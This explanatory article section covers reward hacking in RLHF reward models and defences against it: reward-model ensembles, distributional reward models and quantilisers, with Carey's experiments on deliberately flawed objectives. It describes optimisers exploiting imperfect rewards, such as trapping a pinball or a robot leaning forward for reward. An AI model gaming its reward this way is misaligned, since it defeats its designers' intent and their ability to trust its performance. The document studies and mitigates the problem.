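A policy can also appear stable because it performs poorly to begin with. An earlier method with a CVaR constraint lost little performance under noise or changes in the robot's mass, which Ying and colleagues attribute to a low V. But its mean loss on the Ant robot, where lower is better, was −7, against −3,515 for CPPO, so it had little performance to lose.

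### Language models and learned rewards

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an approximation, so training also favours answers it scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

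One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests two ways to do this. Worst-case optimisation gives each answer the lowest reward that any model in the ensemble predicts. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the models' average reward and lowers it when they disagree. A separate "gold" reward model stands in for true human preferences, so the experimenters can see when the predicted reward rises but the gold reward falls.

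Worst-case optimisation is similar to optimising the tail over models at a very small α, but it is stricter because it can use a different model for every answer.

The experiments used the ensembles in best-of-n sampling and in PPO training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious method led to overoptimisation, but averaging the models' scores did when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. When PPO was used to train the language model, both cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model.

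An ensemble works only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10% of answers, independently of the others. All five then overrate about one answer in 100,000, and a search through 12,500 answers has about a 12% chance of finding one. If the models share a mistake that affects 1% of answers, the search will find about 125 of them, and even the lowest of the five scores for those answers will be too high.

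Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared mistakes of this kind in ensembles. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But even the more varied ensembles failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking, because all their members had similar error patterns.

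Later methods have tried to make ensembles use less computation or be more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys earlier work in which some researchers attach several outputs to one shared network, while others train a small set of extra parameters for each member. The second approach was more effective against reward hacking in one comparison. The survey also covers averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions, and networks that send each answer to specialised components. It notes that a single strengthened reward model can still inherit systematic biases.

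A reward model can also predict a range of rewards for each answer. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trains one to estimate percentiles of the reward, so a developer could minimise CVaR by giving more weight to the low percentiles. This would favour answers that few people strongly dislike. It would be less useful against reward hacking, because a model that overrates an answer may overestimate every percentile of its reward.

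Some errors in a reward model do not draw the optimiser towards bad answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that policy gradient methods learn from answers the language model actually produces, so errors on very improbable answers are harmless. Ranking a bad answer too highly is also harmless if its predicted reward stays below the current average, because training will still move away from it. The paper therefore proposes measuring a reward model's accuracy relative to a particular language model and ignoring these harmless ranking errors.

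An optimiser that learns from sampled answers can miss a failure that is rare enough. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance and training uses 100,000 samples, the chance of ever producing it is about 10%. Rarity gives less protection if the language model changes during training so that an answer that was improbable at the start becomes common. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who can follow a gradient directly to the failure.

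### Capping the optimiser

CVaR limits an imaginary adversary to a likelihood ratio of 1/α. A real attacker can ignore that limit, but designers can impose it on a system they control. Jessica Taylor proposed such a system, called a quantiliser, in a paper presented in 2016. *New paper* (2015), a summary from her employer at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that uses its imperfect objective to rank actions from a trusted baseline, then picks at random from the top fraction q. The baseline could be the actions a person would probably take.

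Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the baseline and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Because the quantiliser keeps only a share q of the baseline and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any harm that the objective leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)c(a) = E_P[c]/q.

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. If a human trader would take a market-crashing action once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000. An agent that maximises profit would take it every time if it were the most profitable action.

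The quantiliser's distribution is the one that attains the maximum in CVaR's dual theorem when the objective's reward replaces the loss. It has the highest expected reward among all distributions whose likelihood ratio to the baseline is at most 1/q. Its expected harm is at most the CVaR of the harm under the baseline at level q, which can be well below E_P[c]/q.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n answers is, so the chance of choosing a harmful answer is at most n times the chance that a single answer is harmful. If one answer in a million is harmful, choosing from 12,500 answers gives a harmful one at most 1.25% of the time.

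A Kullback-Leibler penalty is weaker in this respect, because it allows much larger likelihood ratios on rare answers. At a divergence of 1, a one-in-a-million answer can reach a probability of about 9.5%. A quantiliser with the same divergence has q = 0.37 and can raise that answer's probability to at most 2.7 in a million.

Softer constraints can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its formal setting, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the reward in astronomical detail. It also proves that for any amount of detail there is some imperfect reward that improves on existing performance if the agent stays close enough to a baseline distribution. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding that reward.

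Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the quantiliser's guarantee holds. Let h(a) be the hidden loss, the amount by which the true loss of an action exceeds the loss that the objective records. Suppose its average under the baseline is at most k, and the objective never overstates the loss by more than c, so that h(a) ≥ −c. Then h + c is never negative, and the bound above gives

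E_Q[h] ≤ (k + c)/q − c.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 10 if c = 0 and at most 55 if c = 5. If c has no limit, the quantiliser's hidden loss has no guaranteed limit, because large hidden benefits from some baseline actions can offset large hidden harms from others, and the quantiliser may select only the harmful ones. Imitating the baseline is then the only strategy with a guaranteed limit. Carey also proves that if some action outside the baseline's support can have unlimited hidden harm, any strategy that might take it has no such guarantee.

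The cap can fail when the agent acts repeatedly, a weakness that MIRI acknowledges. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent takes ten particular actions in a row, and the baseline takes each with probability 0.1. The baseline causes the harm once in 10 billion runs, but a quantiliser that applies q = 0.1 afresh at each step could take all ten actions with certainty. Applying the cap to whole plans avoids this, but the agent can then improve less on the baseline. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to MDPs by treating the harm as an unknown penalty in the reward, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

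Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the best fraction q of recorded human attempts.

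Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilisers had a better true score each time. On the hopping task, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the attempts, but on the other two tasks quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball.

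Scarce data may explain part of this. At q = 0.01, the network learns from about 38 of the 3,835 hopping attempts, 9 of the 901 driving attempts and 4 of the 380 pinball games. The guarantee applies to the exact distribution Q, but a network trained on only four games may take actions that no player in those games took.
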